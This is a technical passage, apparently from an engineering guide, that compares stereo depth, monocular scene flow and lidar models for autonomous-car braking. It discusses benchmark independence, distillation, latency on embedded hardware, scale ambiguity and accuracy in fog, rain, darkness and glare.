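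Fine-tuning still helps. On ETH3D's separate test images, BP-1 fell from 1.52% zero-shot to 0.26% after fine-tuning. The KITTI scores are also less reassuring for braking than they look. The Fast-FoundationStereo paper lists FoundationStereo with a disparity error above 1 pixel on 18.65% of the pixels in KITTI 2015. With KITTI's cameras, the earlier 5-metre margin at 100 km/h allows an error of only about 0.29 pixels. An unknown part of that 18.65% comes from errors in KITTI's laser and calibration data, so KITTI cannot show whether a network meets the 0.29-pixel limit.

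### How independent the tests are

Training on Virtual KITTI 2's copies of KITTI drives may have improved FoundationStereo's results on KITTI. Training the same network on the same mixture without those copies would isolate the effect, but Wen and colleagues do not report that experiment.

Results for Selective-IGEV allow a rough estimate of how much Virtual KITTI 2 improves FoundationStereo's scores. Trained only on the new dataset, which includes no copy of KITTI, Selective-IGEV has a D1 error of 3.0% on KITTI 2012 and 4.4% on KITTI 2015. This is good evidence that some transfer to real roads is genuine. FoundationStereo is the better network. When both were trained on Scene Flow alone, its error was lower by 1.3 percentage points on KITTI 2012 and 0.7 on KITTI 2015. Subtracting those differences from Selective-IGEV's scores gives expected errors for FoundationStereo of 1.7% and 3.7%. Its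 actual errors are 2.3% and 2.8%, so Virtual KITTI 2 might explain 0.9 points of improvement on KITTI 2015 but none on KITTI 2012. The estimate is too crude to establish whether Virtual KITTI 2 made a difference.

DrivingStereo provides a more independent test on real roads, because FoundationStereo's training mixture did not include it. Jing and colleagues measured a D1 of 3.85% in cloudy weather and 4.31% in sunshine, about a third to a half higher than the same network's 2.83% on KITTI 2015. Part of the difference may arise because they scored the images at full resolution, where a 3-pixel limit is probably stricter. But the way DrivingStereo's labels were cleaned probably lowers the measured error. For clear weather, a D1 of about 4% is a safer starting assumption than 2.8%.

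Test data can also influence a network through its designers' choices. Wen and colleagues compared many versions of FoundationStereo on the 15 image pairs in Middlebury's training set and kept the settings that did best. Their main Middlebury result appears to come from the same 15 pairs. Jing and colleagues chose their filters and thresholds by comparing scores on KITTI, ETH3D and Middlebury, the same benchmarks on which they report zero-shot results. Neither team trained on the test images, but a design picked from dozens because it did well on 15 pairs will probably do slightly worse on new pairs.

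A carmaker can avoid these problems by testing the network on recordings from its own cameras that the designers never used to train it or to choose between versions. It also needs a list of all the network's training data, including the images used to train Depth Anything V2, which Wen and colleagues do not itemise.

### What self-curation removed

Random rendering sometimes produces pairs that no network could match. Wen and colleagues removed them automatically, which they call self-curation. They trained a first version of FoundationStereo on the new dataset and tested it on the same data. They discarded any pair where the disparity error exceeded 2 pixels on more than 60% of the image, and rendered a replacement. They did this twice. Their examples of discarded pairs show severely repeated textures, little besides reflections, and plain colour under poor lighting.

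The rationale for curation is that ambiguous samples interfere with training. If an image doesn't contain enough information to determine the disparity, training on it can only teach the network to guess. Curation slightly reduced the BP-2 on Middlebury, from 1.27% to 1.15%.

The removal test raises a safety concern because it discards stereo pairs on which the first version of the network fails, including some that are difficult but solvable. Similar scenes occur on roads, where noise barriers and tunnel tiles repeat and the side of a white lorry can fill most of the view at a junction. The final network has trained less on such scenes than on easy ones, yet it still returns a disparity for every pixel. Testing on Middlebury is unlikely to reveal the harm, because its scenes are indoors and carefully arranged.

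Wen and colleagues do not say how many pairs they discarded. An assessor could ask for the pairs, which would make a useful test set because they have exact ground truth and an earlier version of the network failed on them. Someone would have to separate the difficult pairs from the impossible ones. For the impossible ones, the system should report that the depth is unknown, which requires a separate function for detecting unreliable estimates.

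### Faster networks

FoundationStereo takes 0.7 seconds to process an image on an A100, longer than the total delay of half a second assumed in the braking example. Three newer networks reduce this processing time in different ways.

Fast-FoundationStereo relies mainly on distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The paper replaces the two feature networks with one small network trained to produce the same features, so Depth Anything V2 no longer has to run in the car. It divides the filtering stage into eight blocks, trains 2,584 small substitutes to imitate individual blocks, and calculates which combination gives the lowest expected error within a time limit. It also removes the 60% of the refinement stage's parameters that matter least, then retrains the rest. The student has fewer than 18 million parameters, compared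 with about 375 million in the teacher.

They also trained the student on 1.4 million real stereo pairs taken from internet videos. These pairs have no laser measurements, so FoundationStereo supplied the disparities. To remove its mistakes, Wen and colleagues compared the surface directions in each disparity map with those from a separate single-image depth network, and kept a pair only if the two agreed on more than 60% of the pixels outside the sky. This filter again discards what they call "overly challenging samples". It also tends to discard scenes in which the single-image network is wrong and stereo is right, although these could teach the student when to rely on matching rather than appearance.

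Lite Any Stereo V2 has no monocular prior. It comes in four sizes, S, M, L and H, and filters the cost volume with two-dimensional convolutions to reduce computation. Jing and colleagues trained it in three stages: first on 1.8 million rendered pairs, then on distorted copies of those images, and finally on half a million real pairs with disparities from FoundationStereo. Nearly all of the improvement on KITTI 2015 came from the real images. For size M, the D1 was 4.66% after the first stage, 4.65% after the second and 3.61% after the third. Adding 1.4 million more real pairs from the same collection of internet videos made the results slightly worse, which Jing and colleagues attribute to limited resolution and quality.

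Liu, He and Gong (2026) trained *WAVE-Stereo* without a monocular prior or a teacher, in a single stage on nine datasets, including FoundationStereo's rendered pairs and Virtual KITTI 2. At each refinement step, the network looks up matching scores, as FoundationStereo does, but it also shifts the right image's features by the current disparity and compares them with the left image's. If the disparity is correct, the features line up, and any mismatch indicates what to correct. Every third step also shares information across the whole image, which helps on blank surfaces. Its D1 on KITTI 2015 is 3.18%, so a network can come within half a percentage point of FoundationStereo on this benchmark without a monocular prior. The gap is wider on Middlebury, where its BP-3 is 3.92% against FoundationStereo's 1.69%.

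Jing and colleagues measured the error rates in the first four rows of the table, using the same procedure for each. All the delays except WAVE-Stereo's are for KITTI-sized images, and FoundationStereo's designers reported its delay themselves. The Orin NX is a small embedded computer, and its figures here are for full power.

| Network | D1, KITTI 2012 | D1, KITTI 2015 | Delay on an A100 | Delay on an Orin NX (8 GB) |
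|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationStereo | 2.51% | 2.83% | 700 ms | Out of memory |
| Fast-FoundationStereo, fastest version | 2.90% | 3.66% | 123 ms | 918 ms |
| Lite Any Stereo V2, size H | 2.64% | 3.31% | 66 ms | 344 ms |
| Lite Any Stereo V2, size M | 2.88% | 3.61% | 29 ms | 101 ms |
| WAVE-Stereo | 3.06% | 3.18% | Not reported (66 ms for a 1280 × 736 image on an RTX 3090, a desktop card) | Not reported |

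All of these networks trained on Virtual KITTI 2, so KITTI is fairer for comparing them with each other than for predicting their errors elsewhere. Jing and colleagues conclude that size H is more accurate overall than Fast-FoundationStereo, but they tested the fastest of its six released versions. The Fast-FoundationStereo paper reports 2.35% and 3.25% for a larger version, slightly better than size H on both KITTI sets.

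Reported delays vary even more between papers. Fast-FoundationStereo's designers measured 41 milliseconds on an A100, while Jing and colleagues, who used a different image size and a smaller version of the network and turned off a software optimisation, measured 123. Liu and colleagues measured 166 milliseconds on an RTX 3090 with larger images. Published tables can also contain mistakes. The Fast-FoundationStereo paper gives another network, BANet-2D, the same scores on KITTI 2012 as on KITTI 2015 for all four measures, which is almost certainly a copying error.

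### Testing again after distillation

A distilled student model can match its teacher on one benchmark and fall well behind on another. Fast-FoundationStereo's D1 on KITTI 2012 is 2.35%, close to its teacher's 2.30%, but its BP-2 on Middlebury is 2.20% against 1.10%, and its BP-1 on ETH3D is 1.22% against 0.50%. Testing only on KITTI would therefore miss the accuracy lost in distillation. The DrivingStereo results for clear weather are somewhat reassuring, because even the fastest version's D1 is within 0.05 points of its teacher's, and neither network trained on that dataset.

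The test results for FoundationStereo therefore can't replace tests of a network distilled from it. The engineer has to measure the error at each distance again, and repeat the tests in bad weather and on unusual surfaces and the simulation of the planner. The same applies after further pruning, a change in the number of refinement steps, or conversion to lower numerical precision. Small and distant objects need particular attention, because the distilled network can closely match FoundationStereo on average and still get the depth wrong at the few pixels that cover a pedestrian.

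Distillation also passes on mistakes. Fast-FoundationStereo reports that its model inherits the weakness of its teacher, FoundationStereo, on translucent surfaces. If FoundationStereo places a glass barrier at the wrong depth and the filter misses the mistake, the student learns the wrong depth as the correct answer. An engineer therefore shouldn't use FoundationStereo to produce the reference values for testing its student, because shared errors would count as correct. Fast-FoundationStereo and Lite Any Stereo V2 are also a weak check on each other, because both learned from FoundationStereo and their errors are likely to coincide more often than those of unrelated sensors.

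Jing and colleagues show that a student can also outperform its teacher. On DrivingStereo, size H has a D1 of 2.97% in cloudy weather and 3.16% in sunshine, well below FoundationStereo's 3.85% and 4.31%. But its third training stage used other images from DrivingStereo, so the test is not independent for this network. The result is still useful to a carmaker because it suggests that disparities predicted by a large network on unlabelled recordings from the car's own cameras can improve a small network without any lidar. The carmaker would then need separate recordings for the test.

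### Selection criteria

The quickest way to narrow the choice is to compare the models' delays on the car's own computer. On the Orin NX, the fastest version of Fast-FoundationStereo takes 918 milliseconds, which rules it out for the 100 km/h example. Size H of Lite Any Stereo V2 leaves about 0.16 of the assumed 0.5 seconds for the camera, planner and brakes, while size M leaves 0.4. A production car may have a much faster computer, so the engineer should measure the delay there, at the working resolution and with the other software running. Size M's delay rises from 101 to 225 milliseconds when the Orin NX is limited to 10 watts, and heat may slow a computer in the same way.

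The camera rig can exclude further candidates. WAVE-Stereo handles disparities only up to 192 pixels. On the example rig, it can therefore measure distances beyond 2.6 metres, but doubling fB to improve accuracy at long range would raise that minimum to 5.2 metres. Finer images can also make the estimates worse. On Middlebury at half resolution, FoundationStereo's error exceeds 1 pixel on 2.49% of pixels. At full resolution, its error exceeds the equivalent threshold of 2 pixels on 4.8% of pixels. The engineer should test each network at the resolution and camera spacing that the car will use.

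The engineer should choose among the remaining candidates by their accuracy on independent recordings. This requires the signed disparity error on vehicles and pedestrians at each distance, which can be compared with the limits from the braking task. None of these papers reports that error. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in D1 on KITTI is a poor reason to prefer one network. A complete record of the training data is a better reason, because without it nobody can establish which recordings are independent. The record should include any teacher, any monocular prior and the samples that curation removed. FoundationStereo is too slow for the car on the published figures, but it can still label training images for a smaller network, provided the final test relies on lidar or another independent measurement.

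## Choosing a monocular scene flow model

A monocular scene flow network estimates movement with little extra hardware and could also serve as a check on the stereo pair. The hard part is separating a point's distance from its movement, because one camera records only their combined effect.

### Near and slow, or far and fast

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s and records ten frames a second, so its camera advances 1.5 metres between frames. The focal length is 700 pixels. A point lies 70 pixels to the right of the image centre in one frame and 77 pixels in the next. Several scenes would produce exactly this movement:

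- A cyclist 11 metres ahead rides away at 5 m/s, and the gap shrinks to 10 metres.
- A post 16.5 metres ahead stands still, and the gap shrinks to 15 metres.
- A car 33 metres ahead approaches at 15 m/s, and the gap shrinks to 30 metres.

In each scene, the distance falls by one-eleventh between the frames, so the image position grows from 70 to 77 pixels. The camera also draws level with the object one second after the later frame in every case. But the right response differs, because the planner has to remove 10 m/s of closing speed to avoid the cyclist and 15 m/s to avoid the post, while the oncoming car is 3.3 metres to the side and will pass in the next lane.

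To choose between these scenes, the network relies on cues such as the usual size of a bicycle and where an object touches the road. An error in either distance or image movement produces a wrong speed. If the network places the oncoming car at 36.3 metres instead of 33, the car's estimated speed rises from 15 to 18 m/s. If the distance is right but the measured image movement is one pixel too small, the estimate falls to about 11 m/s. Liang and colleagues describe depth and motion as entangled for this reason, and argue that one network should estimate both.

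### From KITTI-trained models to a zero-shot model

Mono-SF, the earliest monocular scene flow method (2019), approximated a street as flat patches and rigid objects. Other methods estimated depth, optical flow and camera motion separately and combined the results. Self-Mono-SF (2020) instead output a depth and a three-dimensional motion vector for every pixel. It is self-supervised, so it needs no labelled motion. During training, software uses the predicted depth and motion to reconstruct one image from another, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference in colour between the reconstructed and real images.

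Several successors kept this approach. Multi-Mono-SF added more frames, RAFT-MSF refined its estimate in repeated steps, and EMR-MSF used the fact that all stationary surroundings share the camera's motion. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT-MSF++*, extended RAFT-MSF from two frames to three. They list these errors on KITTI's test set, without fine-tuning on labelled motion:

| Model | Scene flow error (SF) | Parameters | Time per estimate |
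|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Mono-SF | 49.54% | 5.8 million | 0.03 s |
| Multi-Mono-SF | 44.04% | 7.5 million | 0.21 s |
| RAFT-MSF | 34.98% | 5.7 million | 0.13 s |
| EMR-MSF | 19.74% | Over 76 million | 0.25 s |
| RAFT-MSF++ | 24.14% | 8.2 million | 0.20 s |

The error has more than halved since 2020, but it was measured on the same roads and cameras that supplied the training data. RAFT-MSF++ needs stereo pairs for training, although it runs on a single camera. The known spacing of KITTI's cameras gives the network its scale in metres. With a different lens or camera height, the network's learned link between appearance and distance may not hold.

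### How the zero-shot model works

Liang and colleagues' 2025 model builds on DUSt3R and MASt3R, two networks that reconstruct stationary scenes from a pair of images without being given the camera positions. Its transformer has the same structure as theirs, so training can start from their weights. A shared encoder converts patches of both frames into features, and two decoders then exchange information between the frames.

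Three output layers follow. Two produce point maps, one for each frame, which give every pixel's three-dimensional position relative to the first camera position. The third produces a map of three-dimensional offsets. These combine camera and object motion, so even a parked van has an offset, which points towards the car.

The starting weights make a large difference to accuracy. On KITTI, the average error was 1.071 metres per frame with a random start, 0.588 with DUSt3R's weights and 0.452 with MASt3R's. But the random start put slightly more points (42.0% against 39.8%) within the strictest limit, an error below 5 centimetres or 5%, so the better weights seem mainly to have prevented large errors. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot recover from failures of the pretrained one.

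Some training datasets give distances in metres, while others give only relative sizes. For data in metres, the training procedure compares predictions with the true values directly. For relative data, it first normalises the predicted points and offsets by dividing them by the average predicted distance from the camera, and does the same with the true values. The network can then learn shape and movement from relative data without learning a false scale. The error on KITTI was 0.452 metres when only the relative data was normalised, 0.899 metres when all the data was normalised, and 0.758 metres when none was.

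Training also checks the predicted offsets against optical flow. The software adds each offset to its predicted point, projects the start and end positions into the image, and compares the resulting pixel movement with the reference optical flow. This links the point maps to the offsets, which come from separate output layers. Adding this check reduced the error from 0.501 to 0.452 metres. Where a dataset had no optical flow, the researchers used estimates from another network, RAFT, so some training labels contain RAFT's mistakes.

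### Why offsets did better

Liang and colleagues tried two other ways of expressing movement. In one, the network output each point's position after the movement and software subtracted the starting position, which gave an error of 0.618 metres on KITTI. In the other, the network output the change in depth and the optical flow, and the error was 11.905 metres.

Estimating movement by subtracting two positions is risky because the distances are much larger than the movement. For example, a parked van 40 metres away might come 1.5 metres nearer between frames. If each position has an independent error of 3%, or 1.2 metres, the difference has a typical error of 1.7 metres, which is more than the movement. A network that predicts the movement directly with a 10% error is off by 0.15 metres. In practice the two position errors are probably similar and partly cancel, since the measured gap between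 the methods was only 0.17 metres.

Depth change plus optical flow can also turn errors in a point's starting position into false movement. The software finds where the point ends up by projecting a ray through the pixel where it arrives, then subtracts the predicted starting position. If the network has placed the start 11 metres to the side instead of 10, the extra metre counts as sideways movement. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor result to unknown camera poses (the camera's position and direction at each moment). A few very large errors may also dominate the average, since 31.1% of points still met the strictest limit, compared with 28.1% for subtracted positions.

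### The training data

All six training datasets are synthetic. The shares below are based on how many samples the training procedure draws from each dataset per epoch, or training round.

| Dataset | Content | Frames | Share of each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Simulated driving | 150,000 | 20% |
| Dynamic Replica | Indoor scenes | 72,000 | 19% |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | Copies of KITTI drives | 35,000 | 10% |
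| MOVi-F | Moving everyday objects | 137,000 | 36% |
| PointOdyssey | Indoor scenes and moving objects | 100,000 | 14% |
| Spring | Animated film | 4,000 | 1% |

Some datasets have several cameras, which brings the total to over one million samples. But training ran for 50 rounds of 10,000 samples, so it used at most half a million of them, and only about 30% were driving scenes.

The training set excludes PointOdyssey's scenes with smoke. Smoke is hard to label because a pixel may show both the smoke and the surface behind it. Fog and spray pose the same problem on a road, so a carmaker shouldn't assume that the training set covers them just because it is large.

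The images were also small, at 512 × 288 pixels, and the tests shrank each image to a width of 512. A car 80 metres away is about 16 pixels wide in an original KITTI image, but only 6 to 7 pixels wide after shrinking. A car travelling at 100 km/h must start braking at about this distance, when the obstacle covers very few pixels of the network's input.

### Errors on KITTI and the other test sets

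Liang and colleagues trained a separate zero-shot version for each test set, excluding the related data. They compared these versions with Self-Mono-SF and with OpticalExpansion, which infers movement in depth from changes in an object's apparent size. Other baselines combined RAFT's optical flow with depth from DUSt3R, MASt3R, Depth Anything V2 or MonST3R, which adapts DUSt3R to moving scenes. The table gives average end-point errors (EPE) in metres per frame.

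| Method | KITTI | Virtual KITTI 2 | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, all six datasets | 0.452 | 0.190 | 0.013 |
| Liang and colleagues, zero-shot | 0.641 | 0.409 | 0.014 |
| Self-Mono-SF, trained on KITTI | 0.454 | 0.294 | 1.005 |
| OpticalExpansion with MASt3R | 2.537 | 1.809 | 0.029 |
| RAFT with Depth Anything V2 | 1.835 | Not scored | 0.208 |
| RAFT with DUSt3R | 2.088 | 2.279 | 0.275 |
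| RAFT with MASt3R | 3.320 | 2.946 | 0.610 |
| RAFT with MonST3R | 3.594 | 2.206 | Not scored |

Neither version of the new model trained on real KITTI images. The version with an error of 0.452 metres trained on Virtual KITTI 2. The zero-shot version did not, but it did train on SHIFT, which also contains simulated driving. Training on Virtual KITTI 2 alone gave an error of 0.569 metres on KITTI, lower than training on the five other datasets together. A small amount of data that resembles the test roads can therefore reduce error more than a large amount of less similar data. MASt3R's training images need the same check for independence as those of Depth Anything V2.

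The results support estimating depth and motion together, because every zero-shot combination with separate optical flow did much worse. Poor camera poses, which the software had to estimate for DUSt3R and MASt3R, may explain some of the gap on KITTI. They cannot explain the whole gap, because the same combinations received the true poses on Virtual KITTI 2 and still had errors of more than 2 metres.

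Self-Mono-SF matches the new model on KITTI, but its error on Spring is about 70 times larger, which shows the limits of training on one dataset. The new model is the better choice for unfamiliar scenes.

It's still far from accurate enough for braking. In the zero-shot KITTI test, only about 10% of points had an error below both 0.3 metres and 10% of the true movement. At ten frames a second, an error of 0.3 metres per frame is 3 m/s, more than the 2.3 m/s allowed in the earlier example of a slower car ahead. The Spring result is also worse than it looks. More than 99% of points met the strictest limit, but 79% failed the test that includes the 10% limit. Most points in Spring move so little that an error of a few centimetres can be a large share of their movement.

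### Scores that include the true scale

A benchmark has the true distances, so its software can correct the scale of an estimate before scoring it. The software finds the median ratio of true to estimated distance, then multiplies every estimated point and movement by that ratio. A car on the road can't make this correction because it doesn't have the true distances.

In Liang and colleagues' zero-shot KITTI test, 92% of points were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth after correction, but only 24% were without it. Self-Mono-SF reached 88% on KITTI without correction, because it had learned the scale of KITTI's cameras. It reached only 4% on Spring. A carmaker that can train on recordings from its own cameras might therefore get a more accurate scale from a specialised model than from a zero-shot one.

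The supplement describes how to rescale the new model's points and movements where a test requires it, and says that the researchers rescaled the baselines too, but it does not identify which scene flow scores include this correction. The error in a car may therefore be larger than the 0.641 metres reported on KITTI. If the scale is 25% too large, a parked van that comes 1.5 metres nearer between frames appears to come 1.875 metres nearer. Subtracting the car's own movement of 1.5 metres, measured at the wheels, leaves 0.375 metres per frame. At 10 frames per second, the planner would receive a speed of 3.75 m/s towards the car for a van that is parked.

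### RAFT-MSF++ and the nearly stationary car

RAFT-MSF++ estimates movement forwards and backwards from the middle of three frames. A point that disappears behind another vehicle in the next frame is often visible in the previous one, so the network can use the earlier view. During training, software also divides the image into objects, fits one rigid movement to the reliable points on each, and penalises estimates for hidden points that differ from that movement. Sun and colleagues report an error of 25.38% for hidden pixels on KITTI's labelled training images, which the network had not trained on, compared with 63.19% for RAFT-MSF and 28.47% for EMR-MSF.

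This training aid ignores objects whose reliable points are more than 25 metres away on average. It also treats each object's motion as a single rigid movement, which describes a walking person poorly.

Sun and colleagues tested their KITTI-trained model zero-shot on three other datasets. Cityscapes has city streets, nuScenes has different cameras and some night driving, and Spring is animated. They reported example pictures but no error scores. The pictures show plausible outlines and directions of movement, including for pedestrians. The pictures can't show whether a speed is right, because a wrong scale leaves the outlines unchanged. The researchers say that scores on Spring would suffer from severe scale ambiguity. These tests are a reason to try the model on new roads, but they aren't evidence that it is accurate there.

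The model is also known to fail when the car is almost stationary, for example at a red light. As a camera moves, near points shift in the image more than far ones. This effect, called parallax, works like stereo, with the distance travelled as the camera spacing. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a post 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side shifts by 3.7 pixels between frames when the car moves at 15 m/s, by 0.23 pixels at 1 m/s, and not at all at a standstill. Sun and colleagues show that the disparity estimate becomes inaccurate at such low speeds, which causes errors in the scene flow.

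Earlier models reportedly have the same weakness. EMR-MSF avoids it by taking depth from a separate single-image network, which does not need parallax. The timing of the failure is a problem for a driverless car stopped at a crossing, because its planner needs data on whether anyone is walking in front before the car pulls away. The car could store depth measurements from its approach, but these would not help with a pedestrian who arrives later.

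Parallax is also weak for obstacles straight ahead at high speed. The side of a stationary car is about 0.9 metres from the centre of the lane. When a self-driving car approaching at 100 km/h is 78 metres away, that side shifts outwards in the image by only 0.3 pixels per frame. The self-driving car has to start braking at this distance, so the network must estimate the distance largely from appearance or compare frames much further apart.

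### Later models of geometry and motion

Two later models change the network's inputs and outputs. *DePT3R* (Alumootil and Vu, 2025) processes many frames together instead of two. For each frame, it outputs the position of every pixel and that pixel's movement to a chosen query frame. It does not chain movements from one frame to the next, so small errors do not accumulate.

DePT3R also takes the focal length as an input, which reduces the scale ambiguity. On Panoptic Studio, a set of real recordings from fixed cameras, the average error was 0.105 metres with this input and 0.174 metres without it. Calibration already gives the focal length of a car's camera, so this input would be easy to add.

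The published tests provide little evidence of how well the model would work in driving. Alumootil and Vu rescaled every prediction to the true distances before scoring, and they list absolute scale behaviour among the questions that need more testing. They did not test on a driving dataset, and they left out PointOdyssey's foggy sequences. The network also does not use the order of the frames, which they think may make it less robust to heavy occlusion and motion blur.

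*SM4RT* (Lo, Lai and Ke, 2026) estimates geometry first and then uses it to estimate motion. It outputs object flow, the movement of each point with the camera's own movement removed. A parked van should have an object flow of zero, whatever the scale of the scene. This avoids the false approach speed of 3.75 m/s in the earlier example, which came from subtracting a correct wheel measurement from an offset with the wrong scale.

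Separating camera motion from object motion afterwards is difficult on real recordings. When Liang and colleagues changed their model to predict movement in the coordinates of one fixed camera position, the error on Virtual KITTI 2 rose only from 0.190 to 0.202 metres. On KITTI, where the camera poses were estimates, it rose from 0.452 to 4.202 metres. Errors in those poses affected both training and scoring. Removing camera motion inside the network therefore looks promising, although the training labels still need accurate poses.

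SM4RT's output is relative, so it gives the right direction for a moving van but not its speed in metres per second until another sensor supplies the scale. Lo and colleagues report better object flow than earlier models on Waymo, a dataset of real driving, but they also trained on other Waymo recordings, so this was not a zero-shot test. The motion labels came from boxes around whole objects, which again treat a pedestrian as rigid.

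### Lidar as the alternative

Lidar has no scale ambiguity, so its scene flow software only has to work out how points moved between two scans. In *UniFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained existing lidar networks on the Argoverse 2, Waymo and nuScenes driving datasets together. On TruckScenes and AEVAScenes, which were not in the training data, the networks' errors were 30.1% and 22.5% lower than those of earlier models trained on single datasets.

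They also trained one network, Flow4D, on each dataset separately and tested it on the others. Its average error on moving objects was between 8 and 20 centimetres per frame (roughly 0.8 to 2 m/s). The camera model's zero-shot error on KITTI was several times larger, at 64 centimetres. The comparison is inexact because the lidar tests used the car's recorded ego-motion, removed the ground and covered different roads, while the camera score also includes stationary surroundings. Even so, only the lidar figures are close to what a planner needs.

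Li and colleagues found that a lidar network's accuracy on fast objects still depends on how many fast objects it trained on. On Waymo's fastest objects, which move more than 2 metres per frame, Flow4D missed about 60% of the movement when trained on nuScenes and 13% when trained on Waymo. A carmaker that trains on city traffic should therefore expect errors on motorways, whether it uses cameras or lidar. The UniFlow models trained only on points within 35 metres. They did better than single-dataset models beyond that range, but stopping from 100 km/h requires good estimates at more than 70 metres.

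### Adding a source of scale

A car can combine a monocular model with another measurement that supplies the missing scale, but each option introduces its own failure mode. The examples assume a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road.

| Source of scale | What it supplies | New failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensors | Distance travelled, which fixes the scale of stationary surroundings | Wheels slip on ice, worn tyres give readings about 2% too long, and a stationary car gets no scale |
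| Inertial sensor | Acceleration, from which software calculates movement | A constant error of 0.05 m/s² grows to 0.5 m/s in ten seconds |
| Camera height | Distance to points on a flat road | If the car pitches by one degree, the image shifts by 12 pixels, while the road 78 metres ahead is only 13 pixels below the horizon |
| Known object sizes | Distance from apparent size | A child 1.2 metres tall appears 42% too far away if the software assumes an adult of 1.7 metres |
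| Second camera | Distance from disparity | A knock spoils the calibration, and depth errors grow with the square of the distance |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed | The software may match a reflection from a bridge to a vehicle below it |
| Lidar | Distance to individual points | Distant objects return few points, and a timing error of 10 milliseconds shifts them by 28 centimetres at 100 km/h |

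Wheel sensors are the obvious first choice because they are already in the car. For a moving vehicle, software can find where the tyres touch the road and use the road's distance at that point as the vehicle's distance. This method fails if another car hides the tyres or if the network's estimate of the road's position is wrong.

Averaging over frames doesn't remove a scale error, so the car should compare at least two sources that fail for different reasons. Wheel sensors and radar are a sensible pair, because a slipping wheel doesn't affect the radar's distance measurements.

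For a car that already has two cameras, stereo scene flow is the better primary source. RAFT-3D, a stereo network, had an error of 4.75% on KITTI with the three-frame method from RAFT-MSF++ added. RAFT-MSF++ had an error of 14.53% with one camera, even after fine-tuning on labelled KITTI images. A monocular model could still provide a second estimate, for example when dirt covers one lens. For unfamiliar roads, the model from Liang and colleagues has the strongest published zero-shot scores of the camera models compared here, but Liang and colleagues don't report its processing time. They also removed its confidence output because it made training unstable, so the car would need another way to recognise bad estimates.

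Before accepting any of these models, the engineer should test it on recordings from the car's own camera, without rescaling its predictions to match the true distances. The engineer should measure speed errors separately for vehicles and pedestrians at each distance, and the test should include the seconds before the car pulls away from a standstill.

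## Testing in rain, fog, darkness and glare

Most of the scores so far come from clear days. Bad weather both degrades the images and lengthens the stopping distance. On the wet road in the braking example, a car at 100 km/h needs 110 metres to stop, and the disparity error that a 5-metre margin allows falls from 0.38 to 0.20 pixels. A network that barely meets the dry-road limit would therefore fail on the wet road even if rain didn't affect its estimates.

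### How weather and light change the images

Fog droplets scatter light. Part of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and the droplets send scattered daylight into the lens instead. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, give the standard equation:

L = L_c·t + L_∞·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

L is the brightness that reaches the camera, L_c is the object's brightness without fog, and L_∞ is the brightness of the fog at a great distance. The distance in metres is d, and β increases with the density of the fog. The object's share of the light, t, shrinks with distance. Visibility, V, is the distance at which t falls to 5%, so V = −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β.

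With β at 0.03 per metre, visibility is 100 metres. The difference in brightness between two patches of an object falls to 41% of its clear-air value at 30 metres and to 10% at 78 metres, where the car has to start braking on a dry road. If the markings on a lorry differ by 40 brightness levels in clear air, they differ by roughly 4 at that distance, while the sensor's noise stays the same. A stereo network then has little to match and must rely on its monocular prior. Haze is a cue to distance in ordinary photographs, so the network may overestimate the distance to a car in fog. Motion estimates also get worse, because they depend on the same faint texture.

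The equation covers fog, mist and haze by day. It doesn't hold for rain or snow, whose particles are too unevenly spread.

A wet road can reflect light like a mirror, which causes errors in stereo depth. Suppose a car 60 metres ahead has its tail lamps 0.75 metres above the road, and the cameras are 1.5 metres above it. A lamp's reflection appears on the road surface 40 metres ahead, but has the disparity of an object 60 metres away. A network that matches the reflection perfectly therefore places that patch of road too far away and below the surface, as if there were a hole. *RobuSTereo* describes such reflections as a common cause of wrong ground depths.

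A raindrop on the left lens blurs part of the left image, and the right image has no matching blur. The stereo network must match the blurred area to something unrelated or guess its depth from the surroundings. The drop also stays in the same place in the image from frame to frame, so a scene flow network may treat it as an object moving at the same speed as the car.

At night the camera can amplify its signal, which also amplifies the noise, or lengthen the exposure, which adds blur. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, a post 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side blurs across 5 pixels. Two synchronised cameras record nearly the same blur, so it probably harms motion estimates more than disparity. Noise differs between the cameras, so it disturbs the matching of their images.

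Low sun drives pixels to their maximum value. These saturated pixels all look alike, so the back of a white van can lose all its texture. Light reflecting inside the lens also produces flare. Because the sun is very far away, identical parallel lenses produce flare spots at about the same position in both images. A network can match those spots at a disparity near zero, which corresponds to a very distant surface.

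Darkness and rain seem to bias single-camera depth estimates in opposite directions. *Synthetic-to-Real Self-supervised Robust Depth Estimation via Learning with Motion and Structure* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks placed more of the scene within 30 metres at night than by day, and more of it far away in rain. The paper suggests that blur from rain makes near objects look distant. Underestimating distance would cause needless braking, and overestimating it would cause late braking. But the day, night and rain images show different scenes, so part of the difference may be real.

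### Why one weather score can't stand for all

*RobuSTereo* compares 14 stereo networks on DrivingStereo's weather images. The table gives D1 for six of them.

| Network | Cloud | Sun | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGEV | 4.2% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| NMRF | 3.2% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 12.1% |
| Selective-IGEV | 4.8% | 4.3% | 13.7% | 5.4% |
| MonSter | 3.2% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| StereoAnything | 2.3% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
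| RobuSTereo | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

NMRF and MonSter are equally accurate in cloud, but NMRF is more than twice as bad in rain. Selective-IGEV does worst in fog. That result is doubtful, because *RoSe* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the reverse for the same network, with a BP-3 of 5.0% in fog and 14.3% in rain. One of the papers may have swapped two columns. The closely related IGEV did worse in rain in both papers, so any mistake is more likely in *RobuSTereo*. Either way, a tester who measured Selective-IGEV in only one of the two conditions could misjudge its error in the other by a factor of nearly three.

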